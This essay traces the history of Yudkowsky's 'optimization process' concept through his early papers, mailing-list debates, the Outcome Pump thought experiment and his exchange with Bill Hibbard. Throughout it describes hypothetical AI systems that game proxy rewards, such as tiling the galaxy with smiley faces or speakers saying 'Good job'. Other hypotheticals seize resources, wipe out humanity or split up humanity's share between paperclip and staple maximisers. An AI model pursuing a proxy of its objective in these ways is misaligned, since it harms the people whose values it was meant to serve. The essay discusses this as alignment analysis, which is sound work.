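Code is the program itself. A sensory modality, such as human vision, handles one kind of information, and an AI might have an extra one for computer code. The mind forms concepts from what its modalities take in, combines concepts into thoughts, and deliberates by putting thoughts in sequence. For the AI in the thunderstorm, the camera and microphone would feed two modalities, and "flash" and "noise" would be concepts. "Flashes cause noise" would be a thought, and reasoning that it should test this with the monitor would be deliberation.

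Yudkowsky got this structure by asking what the parts of the human mind do. He described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body. A person without a heart dies, rather than just becoming slightly less efficient. He blamed the failures of AI on researchers who had picked out one feature of the brain, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected intelligence to follow from it. He called this "physics envy", because physicists do find simple laws beneath complicated events.

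His example of the danger was face recognition, which a designer might leave out because only a social animal seems to need it. Studies of brain damage suggested that the same brain tissue also helps people acquire other very fine visual skills, which an AI might need. He therefore wanted designers to simplify the human plan with "a healthy dose of anxiety". He also complained about researchers who quietly dropped the intuitive meaning of intelligent AI, "AI as recognizable person", and then offered designs that lacked most of the functions of human intelligence.

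He did not want to copy the brain exactly. Evolution was "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", since it had shaped humans for life as hunter-gatherers and built them from slow neurons. The paper's general lesson is still that anyone who wants to build a mind should start by studying the one example available.

The paper sharply distinguishes intelligence from natural selection. An intelligent being can start from the result it wants and reason backward to the actions that would produce it. Natural selection can't do this, because a new gene spreads only if it helps right away. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary eye that needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene is present in 20 percent of the population, only one individual in 3,125 will have all five (0.2⁵), which is too rare for selection to favour the complete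 eye reliably. Each part has to become common before evolution can build on it, while a human engineer can plan all five together.

He called evolution "an unintelligent process" and humans "intelligent processes", so he already had a word for what they share, though he used it only to contrast them. He gave "optimization" no special role either. In the opening pages he mentioned "self-optimizing heuristics", which are rules of thumb that a program can improve for itself, and remarked that a trait might exist without being adaptive, "much less" optimal.

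### One description for evolution and intelligence

In a discussion on the SL4 mailing list, Gordon Worley preferred not to call evolution "intelligence", to avoid confusion. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 18 September 2002, in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, with a set of definitions that covered both evolution and intelligence.

The broadest concept was "nonaccidental success", which means reaching a goal by something other than luck. The goal must recur across different kinds of physical system. Successful reproduction qualifies because it recurs in widely different organisms and explains much of their complexity. Nothing similar explains the behaviour of stars. An intelligence is a system that achieves nonaccidental success by using an internal model of the world. Evolution also achieves it, but without a model.

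Yudkowsky explained both kinds of success with Bayes' theorem. He called anything that works by imperfectly approximating the theorem a "rational physical process". Humans do this when they learn from evidence. Evolution does it too, because the organisms that did well in the past determine which genes are common in the future.

Selection changes the share of a trait in a population by the same arithmetic that evidence changes the probability of a theory, though no part of the population has to know anything. Suppose 10 percent of a population can swim, and swimmers leave twice as many offspring as the rest. If the offspring take after their parents, swimmers will make up 0.2 out of 1.1, or about 18 percent, of the next generation. Now suppose someone gives a theory a 10 percent chance of being true, then sees something twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,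 the new probability is also 0.2 out of 1.1.

This looks like the search for a single principle that he attacked in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The two positions are compatible if the theorem, as a general description of intelligence and evolution, explains why a mind works without telling anyone how to build one. He made a similar point in the paper, writing that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell you where to put them.

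The definitions contained only part of the later idea. The message does not use the word "optimization", and Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from evidence but does not specify a goal. Yudkowsky also did not suggest a way to compare the power of two processes. His requirement that a goal appear regularly in different kinds of system is also a problem, because it seems to exclude the cheesecake builder, whose goal might occur nowhere else in the universe. The thermostat example in the 2001 book was closer to the later idea in this respect, since a thermostat steers toward 73 degrees whether or not anything else does.

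## Where did the general idea of an optimization process come from?

Yudkowsky gave his own account in September 2008, in a series of blog posts about his past mistakes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he wrote that if he had to pick the moment when his "folly broke", it would be when he first understood the idea of an optimization process in full generality. By "folly" he meant his early thinking about AI. He wrote about his younger selves as if they were other people, with names such as Eliezer1997 and Eliezer2002, and criticized them all harshly.

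### Gilliam's objection

The idea traces back to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2002 paper that divided a mind into five levels. After the draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky had described the levels in human thinking and proposed no different ones for AI, so Gilliam asked whether he was staying too close to the human design.

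Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design". He argued that human engineers probably couldn't build one even if it was possible in theory, because they wouldn't understand something so alien while building it. By 2008 he thought this was an excuse, because someone who understands how a thing works can usually build it in many shapes. People who don't understand flight, for example, suppose that a flying machine needs feathers because they can't imagine a design unlike a bird's.

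Yudkowsky showed the same caution in the 2002 paper, where he wrote that humans are only a special case among possible minds. He held back from a theory of minds in general because "two points are not enough to draw a curve" and he had only one, the human mind. When he used nearly the same image in 2008, the points were kinds of process rather than kinds of mind. That gave him two, human intelligence and natural selection, both of which he could already have counted in 2002.

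He blamed his slowness on treating these two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. In 2008 he still thought the differences were large, and it annoyed him when people called both processes "evolutionary". But he now thought he had been wrong to consider the subject only in terms of this contrast, like someone who thinks all fruit is either apples or strawberries.

### A device from an unfinished story

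The third case came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, an admission he called embarrassing. The story had a device that worked by a physical effect that reached across time and left only a narrow set of outcomes possible. The device neither thought nor evolved. He refused to say more in case he ever finished the story.

Because it was only fiction, he felt free to work out what would follow. If C has to happen, then so does B, the earlier event that leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. Somebody who watched A, B and C happen in turn might think a planner had arranged them. A human planner who wants C also works back to B and then to A before acting. In the story, the events come out in the same order without anybody doing this reasoning.

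Yudkowsky described what the three cases had in common as a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

An imaginary device can show that the definition of an optimization process doesn't depend on thinking or evolution, because a reader can take both away and still recognise the result. It can't show that a third kind of optimization process exists. Yudkowsky could have used a real example, the thermostat from his 2001 book, but people design thermostats for a purpose, so it is easy to see one as an extension of human intelligence.

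### The burning building

To show what the device was like, he pointed readers to the Outcome Pump, which he had described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner chooses heads and flips a coin, it lands heads. Nobody lives through a reset, because a future that contains one never happens. The Pump can't violate the laws of physics, and if the owner chooses an outcome that is too unlikely, the Pump breaks down before the outcome occurs.

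In the essay, the Pump's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He asks the Pump only for a future in which she is out of the building. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gas explosion that throws her out and a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody rescues her. Out of 10,000 possible futures, ten have the explosion, one has the rescue, and in the other 9,989 she stays inside. The Pump removes those 9,989, leaving eleven futures, ten of which have the explosion, so the probability of an explosion rises from 0.1 percent to about 91 percent.

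Switching on the Pump doesn't change the relative odds of an explosion and a rescue, so an explosion remains ten times as likely as a rescue. If those odds had been reversed, the mother would have had a 91 percent chance of being rescued. Used like this, the Pump is dangerous only when the most likely way to get what the owner asked for is a bad one.

The same arithmetic produces the chain of causes in the story. Suppose an explosion requires a gas leak, the chance of a leak is 1 in 100, and one leak in ten explodes. Once the owner has asked for his mother to be outside, the chance of a leak is also about 91 percent. An investigator would find a leak, a spark, and an explosion that did exactly what the owner had asked for, and might reasonably suspect a plot.

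The owner of the Pump in the essay can also make some resets more likely than others, so the Pump can change the odds of a future as well as keep or remove it. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin flip has a 99 percent chance of causing a reset if it lands heads and a 1 percent chance if it lands tails. Only 1 in 100 heads survives, compared with 99 in 100 tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

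At the fire, the owner makes a reset less likely the further his mother gets from the centre of the building. This favours violent exits even when they are rare. In the essay, the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Suppose a rescue is ten times as likely as an explosion, but the Pump keeps one in 100 of the futures where an explosion throws her a long way and only one in 10,000 of those where a rescuer sets her down nearby. The explosion then ends up ten times as likely as the rescue, which is 91 percent again.

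The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and a reset is almost certain in any future where somebody presses it. The button is meant to rule out results the owner would hate, but it fails if he dies before pressing it. In the essay, a burning beam flattens him as he reaches for it. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because then his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality, since nobody can foresee every way a wish could be fulfilled.

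He has since warned readers against taking the device for an AI. In a May 2024 note at the top of the essay, he complained that people were citing it as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand human values. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that his point was how much information it takes to specify what people value. But others did use the Pump to explain AI. A later introduction to the same ideas, *value is complex and fragile*, calls it a "more accurate" picture of an advanced AI than a super-butler who does whatever people ask. The comparison is fair in that an AI steering toward a badly chosen outcome may have nothing else in it that would rule out the explosion, but unlike the Pump, the AI could know perfectly well that the owner would be horrified.

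### Why not just say "goals"?

Yudkowsky thought that only hindsight made squeezing the future look like the same idea as achieving goals. He admitted that many AI researchers define intelligence as solving problems or achieving goals, and he mentioned AI researcher Shane Legg's collection of 71 definitions of intelligence.

He objected to the word "goal" itself. He called a goal "a mentalistic object" and pointed out that electrons don't have any. People who hear that a machine has a goal imagine an agent that wants something. They then find it natural to ask whether the goal is a good one, or whether the machine has the wisdom to judge between goals. They may also expect the machine to change its goals on purpose, choose its plans by free will, or realise that its goals aren't what its programmers meant.

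None of this makes sense for the Outcome Pump. Its owner asked for his mother to be outside, but he meant outside and alive. The Pump can't notice the difference, because it only keeps some futures and discards the rest. Wisdom would have to change which futures it keeps, and no part of the device does that.

But an AI's model of the world can include the AI itself and the people who built it, so the AI could correctly work out that they meant something else. Yudkowsky's 2001 design depended on this, and in June 2004, after adopting the new vocabulary, he still wanted the AI to estimate what humanity would decide. So he can't have thought that talk of what the programmers meant is nonsense for every possible machine.

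The Pump is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a machine will correct its target to match its makers' intentions only if they built it to steer toward those intentions. People easily miss this when they talk about goals, because a helpful human assistant makes such corrections without being told to.

The narrower claim was enough to change his mind about the danger. In 2001 he had recommended a Friendly design as a way to be sure, and was unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. With the new idea, he pictured a machine with senses, a model that links each possible action to its outcomes, and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. This design doesn't restrict what the utility function can be, so the same machine with a different function would steer the future toward different outcomes.

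He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense, it would have converted everything it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. One reader complained that he hadn't explained how this followed from the new idea, but he may have meant that tools and stored energy are useful for almost any goal, so a machine that pursued usefulness without any final goal would keep piling them up.

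### Is every mind an optimization process?

The machine Yudkowsky pictured is much more specific than a process that narrows the future. It has a model and a utility function, which natural selection and the Outcome Pump lack. In the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a commenter, Roko, objected that Yudkowsky was conflating the two ideas. Roko said that his own mind did not work the way Yudkowsky described. Any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about certain kinds of futures, but that doesn't make it a maximiser of expected utility.

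Yudkowsky agreed with most of this and still accepted the insight, but he replied that not all minds are good optimizers. He called humans in particular "hacks" and repeated what he had told Ames in 2004, that humans don't maximize expected utility.

Roko also gave an example of a program that isn't a utility maximiser, one that switches forever between two states, A and B. If A were worth more than B, a maximiser would go to A and stay there. Another commenter answered that the program does maximise utility if a whole history of alternating states is worth 1 and every other history is worth 0. Roko accepted this but said it made the idea trivial, because by the same trick every agent maximises something.

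The more general idea has a similar problem. A rock that rolls down a hill ends up in a small region at the bottom, wherever on the slope it started. If that makes the rock an optimization process, the term means very little. Yudkowsky would presumably want to exclude the rock, but in this essay he gave no rule for deciding which narrow regions count.

### How far can the recollection be trusted?

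Yudkowsky said he remembered the important events but wasn't sure what order they happened in, "let alone what year". People who had been there had already corrected him once. The obvious way to check was to read his old writing, but he could hardly stand to. One commenter thought most of it had happened about a year earlier, but dated *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out in June 2001, to "late 2000 or early 2001".

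Ten days later, in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, he gave the same warning and added that he remembers why things happened in his life better than when. If so, his claim that the fictional device led him to the general idea is the most reliable part of his account. But nobody else can check it, because he wouldn't show anyone the story.

Gilliam's question came after the 2002 draft. When Yudkowsky saw what his 1997 design would do, he asked how he could have missed it "for six damned years", which suggests that he saw it in about 2003. This is consistent with his SL4 message of September 2002, where he didn't yet use the word "optimization".

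Yudkowsky also remembered seeing a rigid contrast between evolution and intelligence until the story changed his mind. That is hard to reconcile with the message, in which he had already grouped both under "nonaccidental success".

The 2002 paper doesn't quite match his memory either. Yudkowsky did write of a "fundamental rift" between evolution and deliberate design, but in the same passage he described evolution as design by trial and error "where intelligence equals zero", which puts both on one scale with evolution at the bottom. He also compared evolution, human programmers and optimizing compilers (programs that rewrite other programs to run faster) by the "design pressure" they exert, so his comparison already included a process that was neither a human mind nor natural selection. He thought evolution had probably put more design pressure into the simpler parts of the human brain than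 a team of programmers could put into an AI. A compiler could put more into low-level code than a human could in the same time, because it is fast and doesn't get bored.

Yet all three of these processes produce designs for organisms or programs, whereas the Outcome Pump only affects which events happen. An idea that covers the Pump has to be about outcomes in general, and neither the Pump nor anything like it appears in the two texts from 2002. His account of the last step is therefore believable, but he seems to have been much closer to taking it than he remembered.

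### The phrase in January 2004

The earliest dated use of "optimization process" found so far is from 4 January 2004, about five months before the essay on extrapolated volition. It survives in a reply by Perry Metzger, a member of SL4, who quoted Yudkowsky calling intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process". The phrase may well be older, since Yudkowsky used it without explaining it and Metzger didn't ask what it meant.

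Metzger and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether Darwinian evolution would continue among superintelligent machines. Metzger compared selection to gravitation and thought it would operate wherever competitors with limited resources could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied with a much longer list of conditions, including frequent deaths to free up resources, substantial differences in how well the competitors reproduce, and repetition over many generations. He added that selection uses up the variation it depends on, and then made his remark about intelligence.

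An example with invented numbers shows what he probably meant by "faster". If 1 percent of a population has a trait that gives them 1 percent more offspring than everybody else, the trait needs about 460 generations to reach half the population. An engineer who understands why the trait is useful can put it into every machine in the next version.

Metzger was not persuaded. He said that a slight advantage compounds over time, and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes. He expected intelligence to guide much of the design in future, but competition to keep selecting among the results. This is a reasonable answer, because producing designs faster doesn't by itself stop them from competing.

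Yudkowsky called intelligence a *faster* optimization process, which implies that natural selection is a slower one. By this date, then, he was using the term for the whole category and was already interested in how its members compare. But in the quoted sentence he doesn't mention narrowing the future, and his only examples are the two he had in 2002.

A few days earlier, another member of SL4 had also compared evolution with AI design. In a message they later reprinted in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, they asked why humans are no longer faithful servants of their genes, and what this means for people who want to build a friendly AI. They wrote that genes built our brains "in the hope that we will remain friendly to them". Nothing connects this message with the January argument, but it shows that people on the list could talk about natural selection as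 if it had hopes, which is harder to do with a phrase like "optimization process".

### What he may have taken from others

A commenter asked Yudkowsky in 2008 whether he had come up with the concept of an optimization process or read about it somewhere. He replied to several other comments in the discussion, but no answer to this one has been found. He didn't credit anyone with the idea in the essay either, so any outside influence has to be inferred from what he was reading and writing.

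The best-supported source is evolutionary biology. In the 2002 paper, he cited a 1984 work by the philosopher Elliott Sober for the point that natural selection uses up the variation it depends on. He repeated the point almost word for word in January 2004, immediately before he called intelligence a faster optimization process, so his use of the phrase there drew on what he had learned about the limits of selection. The 2002 paper also relies heavily on the work of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who study the human mind as a product of evolution.

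Yudkowsky had used the verb even earlier, in September 1998, when he wrote on the Extropians mailing list that human genes give rise to "an algorithm that optimizes itself" and then programs the brain. But he was arguing that no one could draw conclusions about one kind of system from another. The economist Robin Hanson asked what he based his own predictions on, if not analogies with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, more or less, that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. A general concept of optimization would have given him a better answer, because it describes something that different systems have in common.

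Decision theory is another likely source, since the utility function in Yudkowsky's picture of the machine comes from there. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* describes how his reading changed his approach to AI. He had once collected techniques like tools in a toolbox, and did not believe that intelligence had mathematical laws. Then he read *Probability Theory* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which presented the subject as a set of rules that no reasoner can break without doing worse. Afterwards he took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to machines that modify themselves. He also learned from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and from psychologists' research on errors of judgment. Gilliam, annoyed that Yudkowsky read only what was free online, also helped by buying him the standard collection of papers on these errors. Yudkowsky did not say that any of these authors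 gave him the idea of an optimization process, and he couldn't remember whether he had read Jaynes before or after he recognised his folly.

AI researchers already had programs that searched many possibilities for a good one. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky discussed search trees and artificial evolution, and he praised EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Mathematicians already used "optimization" to mean finding the best value of something. The idea therefore held little new for readers with this background. One commented on the 2008 essay that he didn't see what the big deal was, perhaps because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms.

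## Why was it thought misleading to call the system a mind?

Yudkowsky gave no reason for the new name in his terminology alert, but an argument in the same essay would supply one. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because humans share a complicated psychology, which a machine need not have. People who think of the machine as a mind will therefore tend to expect human motives and common sense from it. They have less reason to expect these if they think of it only as a process that steers events toward certain outcomes.

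In 2004 he used parts of this argument against other people's plans for AI, but did not set it out in this order. He wrote a fuller version two years later. His claim about people holds up much better than the idea that a different word would help.

### Predicting others by using yourself

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a collection about global catastrophes, gives the fuller version. Yudkowsky's draft (2006) begins by explaining why humans are so alike. A complex organ, like the five-gene eye in his 2002 paper, can evolve only if each of its parts becomes common first, so the whole species ends up with it. Robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

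He thought the same was true of emotions. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. They rarely notice this because they never meet anyone who is different, just as anthropologists don't report that a newly studied tribe breathes air and tells stories.

The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were human, so "What would I do?" was a good question to ask about them. People still ask it about things that aren't human. In the film *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith stays calm until he talks about his disgust with humanity, and then his face takes on the human expression for disgust. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2004 essay that characters in 1950s films seemed stranger to him than most of the aliens and AIs in films of his own time.

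Yudkowsky also cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to many things at once. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. But when they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. A separate group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. This group made the same mistake, though significantly less often.

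The experiment supports the claim that people do this without meaning to, even against their stated beliefs. But it concerned location and attention, while the danger Yudkowsky had in mind comes from false beliefs about motives. It also suggests that a new name would do little to solve the problem, since the subjects knew they were reading about a computer with sensors all over the planet and still pictured something like a person. At most, the smaller effect for Uncomp suggests that a less personal description helps a bit.

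Correcting the mistake once may not get rid of it. Yudkowsky's example was old magazine covers showing a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. If you tell the artist that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, he may answer that an advanced alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The artist no longer assumes that the alien starts with his taste, but he still assumes that its reasoning would lead it to adopt that taste, which is harder to spot.

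### Ten Commandments

In 2004, Yudkowsky aimed this argument at people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, such as ten commandments or the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He called such lists "anthropomorphism" because their inventors imagine how "an attentive human student" would respond and suppose that an AI would respond the same way. A student who hears "Do not steal" already knows what it is like to lose something, and won't conclude that he should stop a friend from borrowing a pencil. The commandment works because the student uses the rest of his human psychology to interpret it.

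An AI that has only rough copies of ten terms from Yudkowsky's sum of human values gives the other 235 a weight of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that locking everyone in a padded room would raise the score for safety by 1 and lower the score for liberty by 50. A person who cares about both would reject the plan because the total is −49. If liberty is not among the AI's ten terms, its total rises by 1 and it builds the rooms, however large the loss of liberty.

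Even this assumed that the programmers had copied ten human drives. Yudkowsky pointed out that most of these proposals didn't attempt to. They offered ten moral statements that sound good to people who already have all the drives, and gave the AI none of the emotions it would need to interpret them sensibly. He thought anyone who made such a proposal would probably fail much earlier and more completely. For example, an AI that was supposed to pay attention to "social entities" might fill the solar system with tiny interacting agents that push billiard balls around.

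The smiley-face example shows the same failure with a single term. Let U₁ be the value of human happiness. The programmers can't write U₁ down, so they train the AI on pictures of smiling people, and it learns V₁, which counts things that look like smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get more smiles by pleasing people, and every happy person adds 1 to both scores. Once it can rearrange molecules, it might turn a gram of matter into a trillion microscopic faces, which would add a trillion to V₁ and nothing to U₁. A programmer who imagines the AI as a pupil will assume that it learned what she meant by the pictures.

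Yudkowsky himself called the AI a mind in the same criticism of anthropomorphism. He wrote that nobody can "build a mind from scratch" out of the statements people use to argue with existing minds. His argument therefore depends on people noticing how much they assume when they use the word "mind", not on denying that an AI is one.

### One AI or several?

That same month, readers on SL4 discussed whether it would be safer to build several AIs that could check each other. Replying to Mark Waser on 30 May 2004, Yudkowsky defended an earlier remark that he could see nothing to gain from this "except a way of anthropomorphizing the issue" and avoiding the hard part. Waser had quoted the remark and attributed it to Yudkowsky, who didn't dispute the attribution.

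Waser imagined a Friendly AI that tests a change to its goals, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change very unexpectedly, and the new goal turns out to be catastrophic. But three other Friendly AIs have not made the change. They see the danger and outvote the first AI, which undoes the change in time. Waser thought that this kind of redundancy was good engineering, and that human history also supported the case for diversity of opinion.

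Yudkowsky replied with part of a letter he had sent on 9 May 2003 to Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology. The excerpt describes a society that uses runners to carry messages. A runner fails if his knees, heart, stomach or any other part fails, so the society learns never to trust an urgent message to a single runner. Then a new kind of runner arrives who can merge with another, so that each part has a spare. The society still insists on separate runners, because in its experience "one runner" has always meant an unreliable one.

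Suppose a runner has three parts, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. He gets through about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If two runners set out separately, the chance that at least one arrives is about 93 percent. A merged runner fails only if both copies of the same part fail. The chance of that is 1 percent for each part, so he gets through about 97 percent of the time. Any set of failures that stops the merged runner would also stop both separate runners, so Yudkowsky was right that merging two runners can't make things worse.

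He also guessed that the merged runner would probably be much more reliable than a dozen separate ones. Whether that is true depends on the number of parts. With three parts, all twelve separate runners would fail only about once in six million attempts. With a hundred parts, the merged runner succeeds about 37 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of the dozen succeeds is about 0.03 percent. His guess is reasonable for the case he cared about, because a mind has a great many parts.

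The rest of the letter is about fairness. Yudkowsky imagined two equally strong AIs, one that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. They might divide the solar system between them to avoid a wasteful fight. People may expect the deal to include humanity, because humans who agree on a rule for living in peace tend to extend it to others. He attributed this tendency to an instinct for fairness, inherited from ancestors who had to get along with near-equals. The two AIs would have no such instinct. They would compute the bargain that suited them, and each would get more if they also divided up whatever humans were using. From a human point of view, they might as well be one AI that wanted both paperclips and staples.

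This doesn't answer Waser, whose four AIs all cared about people already. The story of the runners does answer him, since a single AI could contain the same checks. Waser had anticipated that reply, and thought that one AI with enough internal partitions should count as several. By then the two men disagreed mainly about whether to call such a system one AI or several. It matters more whether the checks are independent, since four AIs with the same flaw would all vote for the same mistake.

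In the letter, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem of getting a system to compute morality is the same whether "we regard it as many minds or one mind". He also called what was to be built a "physical system". A year before he proposed the new name, he already warned that people draw false conclusions from the way they divide a machine into minds.

### Hibbard and the smiling galaxy

The 2006 chapter applied the smiley-face example to a published proposal. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a powerful enough AI might cover the galaxy with such pictures.

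Yudkowsky compared this to a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted 100 new photographs without an error, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky couldn't find a first-hand report and admitted that the story might be apocryphal, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence for it.

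Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley-face example contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple networks can learn that difference, and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

In his answer of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a smiley face. A program can detect even a one-dot difference between two pictures by comparing them. He was asking which category the AI would put each picture in, and the pictures don't contain that information. His example has fifteen training items, with three smiles in the "plus" group and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars in "minus". The grown-up AI then meets eighteen new items, including two more smiles, three smiley faces and some galaxies. "Human smiles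 only" and "smiles and smiley faces" both fit all fifteen training items. There are 262,144 ways to divide the eighteen new items into two groups, and the training items alone don't rule out any of them. People choose the right one without effort because of what they already know and care about.

Hibbard had also predicted that a superintelligence (SI) might realise people would be happier in other physical forms, and then change itself so it could still recognise them as human. Yudkowsky replied that this was "just putting yourself into the SI's shoes" instead of working out how the necessary information would get into the machine.

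Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky three days later. He pointed out that humans agree about most categories, and that nobody thinks a microscopic smiley face is a human being. He argued that an AI would learn to agree with them if its rewards depended on agreement. He had proposed a similar system in 2004, in which signs of agreement from people teach the AI to recognise happiness, and happiness then rewards its actions. He said he based his predictions on the values such an AI would have, not just on empathy. He accepted one correction. He had written that the AI should "recognize" humans and their emotions as accurately as a person does, and he agreed that it was better to say it should "classify" them as humans do.

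Yudkowsky had already objected that if the 2004 system's reward came from signs of agreement, the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" This is the smiley-face problem again, with "agreement" in place of "happiness". Hibbard was right that an AI rewarded for real agreement would learn what people mean, but his programmers would have to build a detector for real agreement and train that on examples too. He also assumed that because humans learn their categories from rewards, an AI that learned from rewards would end up with similar ones. But two people learn similar meanings for "smile" partly because they have the same kind of brain, not only because they have had similar lessons.

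Hibbard's better point was that Yudkowsky's position was inconsistent. Yudkowsky believed that reinforcement learning was not enough for intelligence, and Hibbard wrote that, if so, a machine built on it would never be clever enough to threaten anybody. Yudkowsky can answer this by accepting Hibbard's view of intelligence for the sake of argument. But then his example is not a forecast and shows only that the proposal fails if Hibbard's view is right.

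The exchange also shows that the vocabulary mattered little. Hibbard described AI in terms as impersonal as Yudkowsky's, but according to Yudkowsky he still made the human-centred mistake. Hibbard treated reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, and he counted natural selection as an example.

### How large is the space of possible minds?

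To show how much "AI" might cover, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is for minds nobody has ever met. He thought a person and a petunia might have more in common than two AIs built to different designs. The map is itself part of a larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection belongs in that larger space but outside the map, because it makes complicated machinery without having a mind.

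On this map an AI is both a mind and an optimization process, and in the same passage Yudkowsky used "minds-in-general" and "optimization processes in general" as alternatives. So two years after the terminology alert he was still willing to say "mind", as long as nobody took it to mean a human mind. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared "AI" to a word for everything except ducks, and called it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because the question treats them as a natural group, as humans are.

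If being told that a machine is an AI isn't enough to predict what it will do, people have to look at how it works. Yudkowsky compared this to ordinary engineering. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to show that one bridge will hold a 30-ton truck, not work out what every possible structure would do under it.

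The argument rules out the belief that an AI will be kind because intelligent people often are. But the size of the space of possible minds doesn't show that an AI will be alien either, because it doesn't determine which designs people will build. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes this objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects real AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space, as humans do, and compares this to the way real data fill only a small part of the space they could fill. For example, nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots look like static, but photographs rarely do.

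Pope's comparison shows that the size of the space of possible minds is, by itself, weak evidence that AIs will be unlike humans. It doesn't follow that AIs will fall in the same part of that space as humans. Where they fall depends on how people make them, as Yudkowsky's own comparison with bridges also suggests.

### Is "optimization process" any better?

The history of biology suggests that an impersonal name doesn't stop people from imagining a person. Few biologists thought that natural selection had a mind, but Yudkowsky wrote that many early biologists tried to predict it by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes". Some expected animals to have fewer young for the good of the species, as a sensible planner might arrange. The mistake began to disappear in the late 1960s, when biologists such as George Williams worked through what selection favours. Yudkowsky recommended studying evolutionary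 biology, "preferably evolutionary biology with math", as practice for anyone who wanted to stop anthropomorphising.

The phrase is better at preventing another mistake, which comes from the word "intelligence". When people hear it, Yudkowsky thought, they picture Einstein and forget how much smarter all humans are than mice. Even "artificial superintelligence" may suggest a machine that is brilliant at chess and abstract mathematics but no good at persuading people or planning a long campaign. They may then think that intelligence is no match for a gun, even though human intelligence produced guns. "Really powerful" avoids this because it describes what the system can bring about and leaves open which talents it uses.

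Later commenters thought the new name also had false associations. One associated "optimizer" with a program that improves an aeroplane wing by running a simulator a vast number of times. Such a program never touches a real wing and would need a model of the world before it could do anything outside the simulator. Another commenter compared the renaming to calling the Moon a "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" on the grounds that "Moon" is too vague. The new name presupposes what its supporters ought to prove, that a very intelligent machine will push the whole world toward a fixed result.

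A defender replied that "artificial intelligence" builds in even more assumptions, because it leads people to expect something like a human. "Optimization process" is indeed the wider term, so applying it to an AI claims less. But in practice, readers also take it to imply one goal that overrides everything else. A system can steer events into a small set of outcomes without such a goal, and Yudkowsky himself expected his Friendly AI to settle for good enough. One of the critics also imagined a machine whose goal is to complete a task while disturbing the world as little as possible. A cleverer version would find a gentler way to do it and so have less visible effect. "Really powerful" describes that machine poorly, though the definition of an optimization process still covers it.

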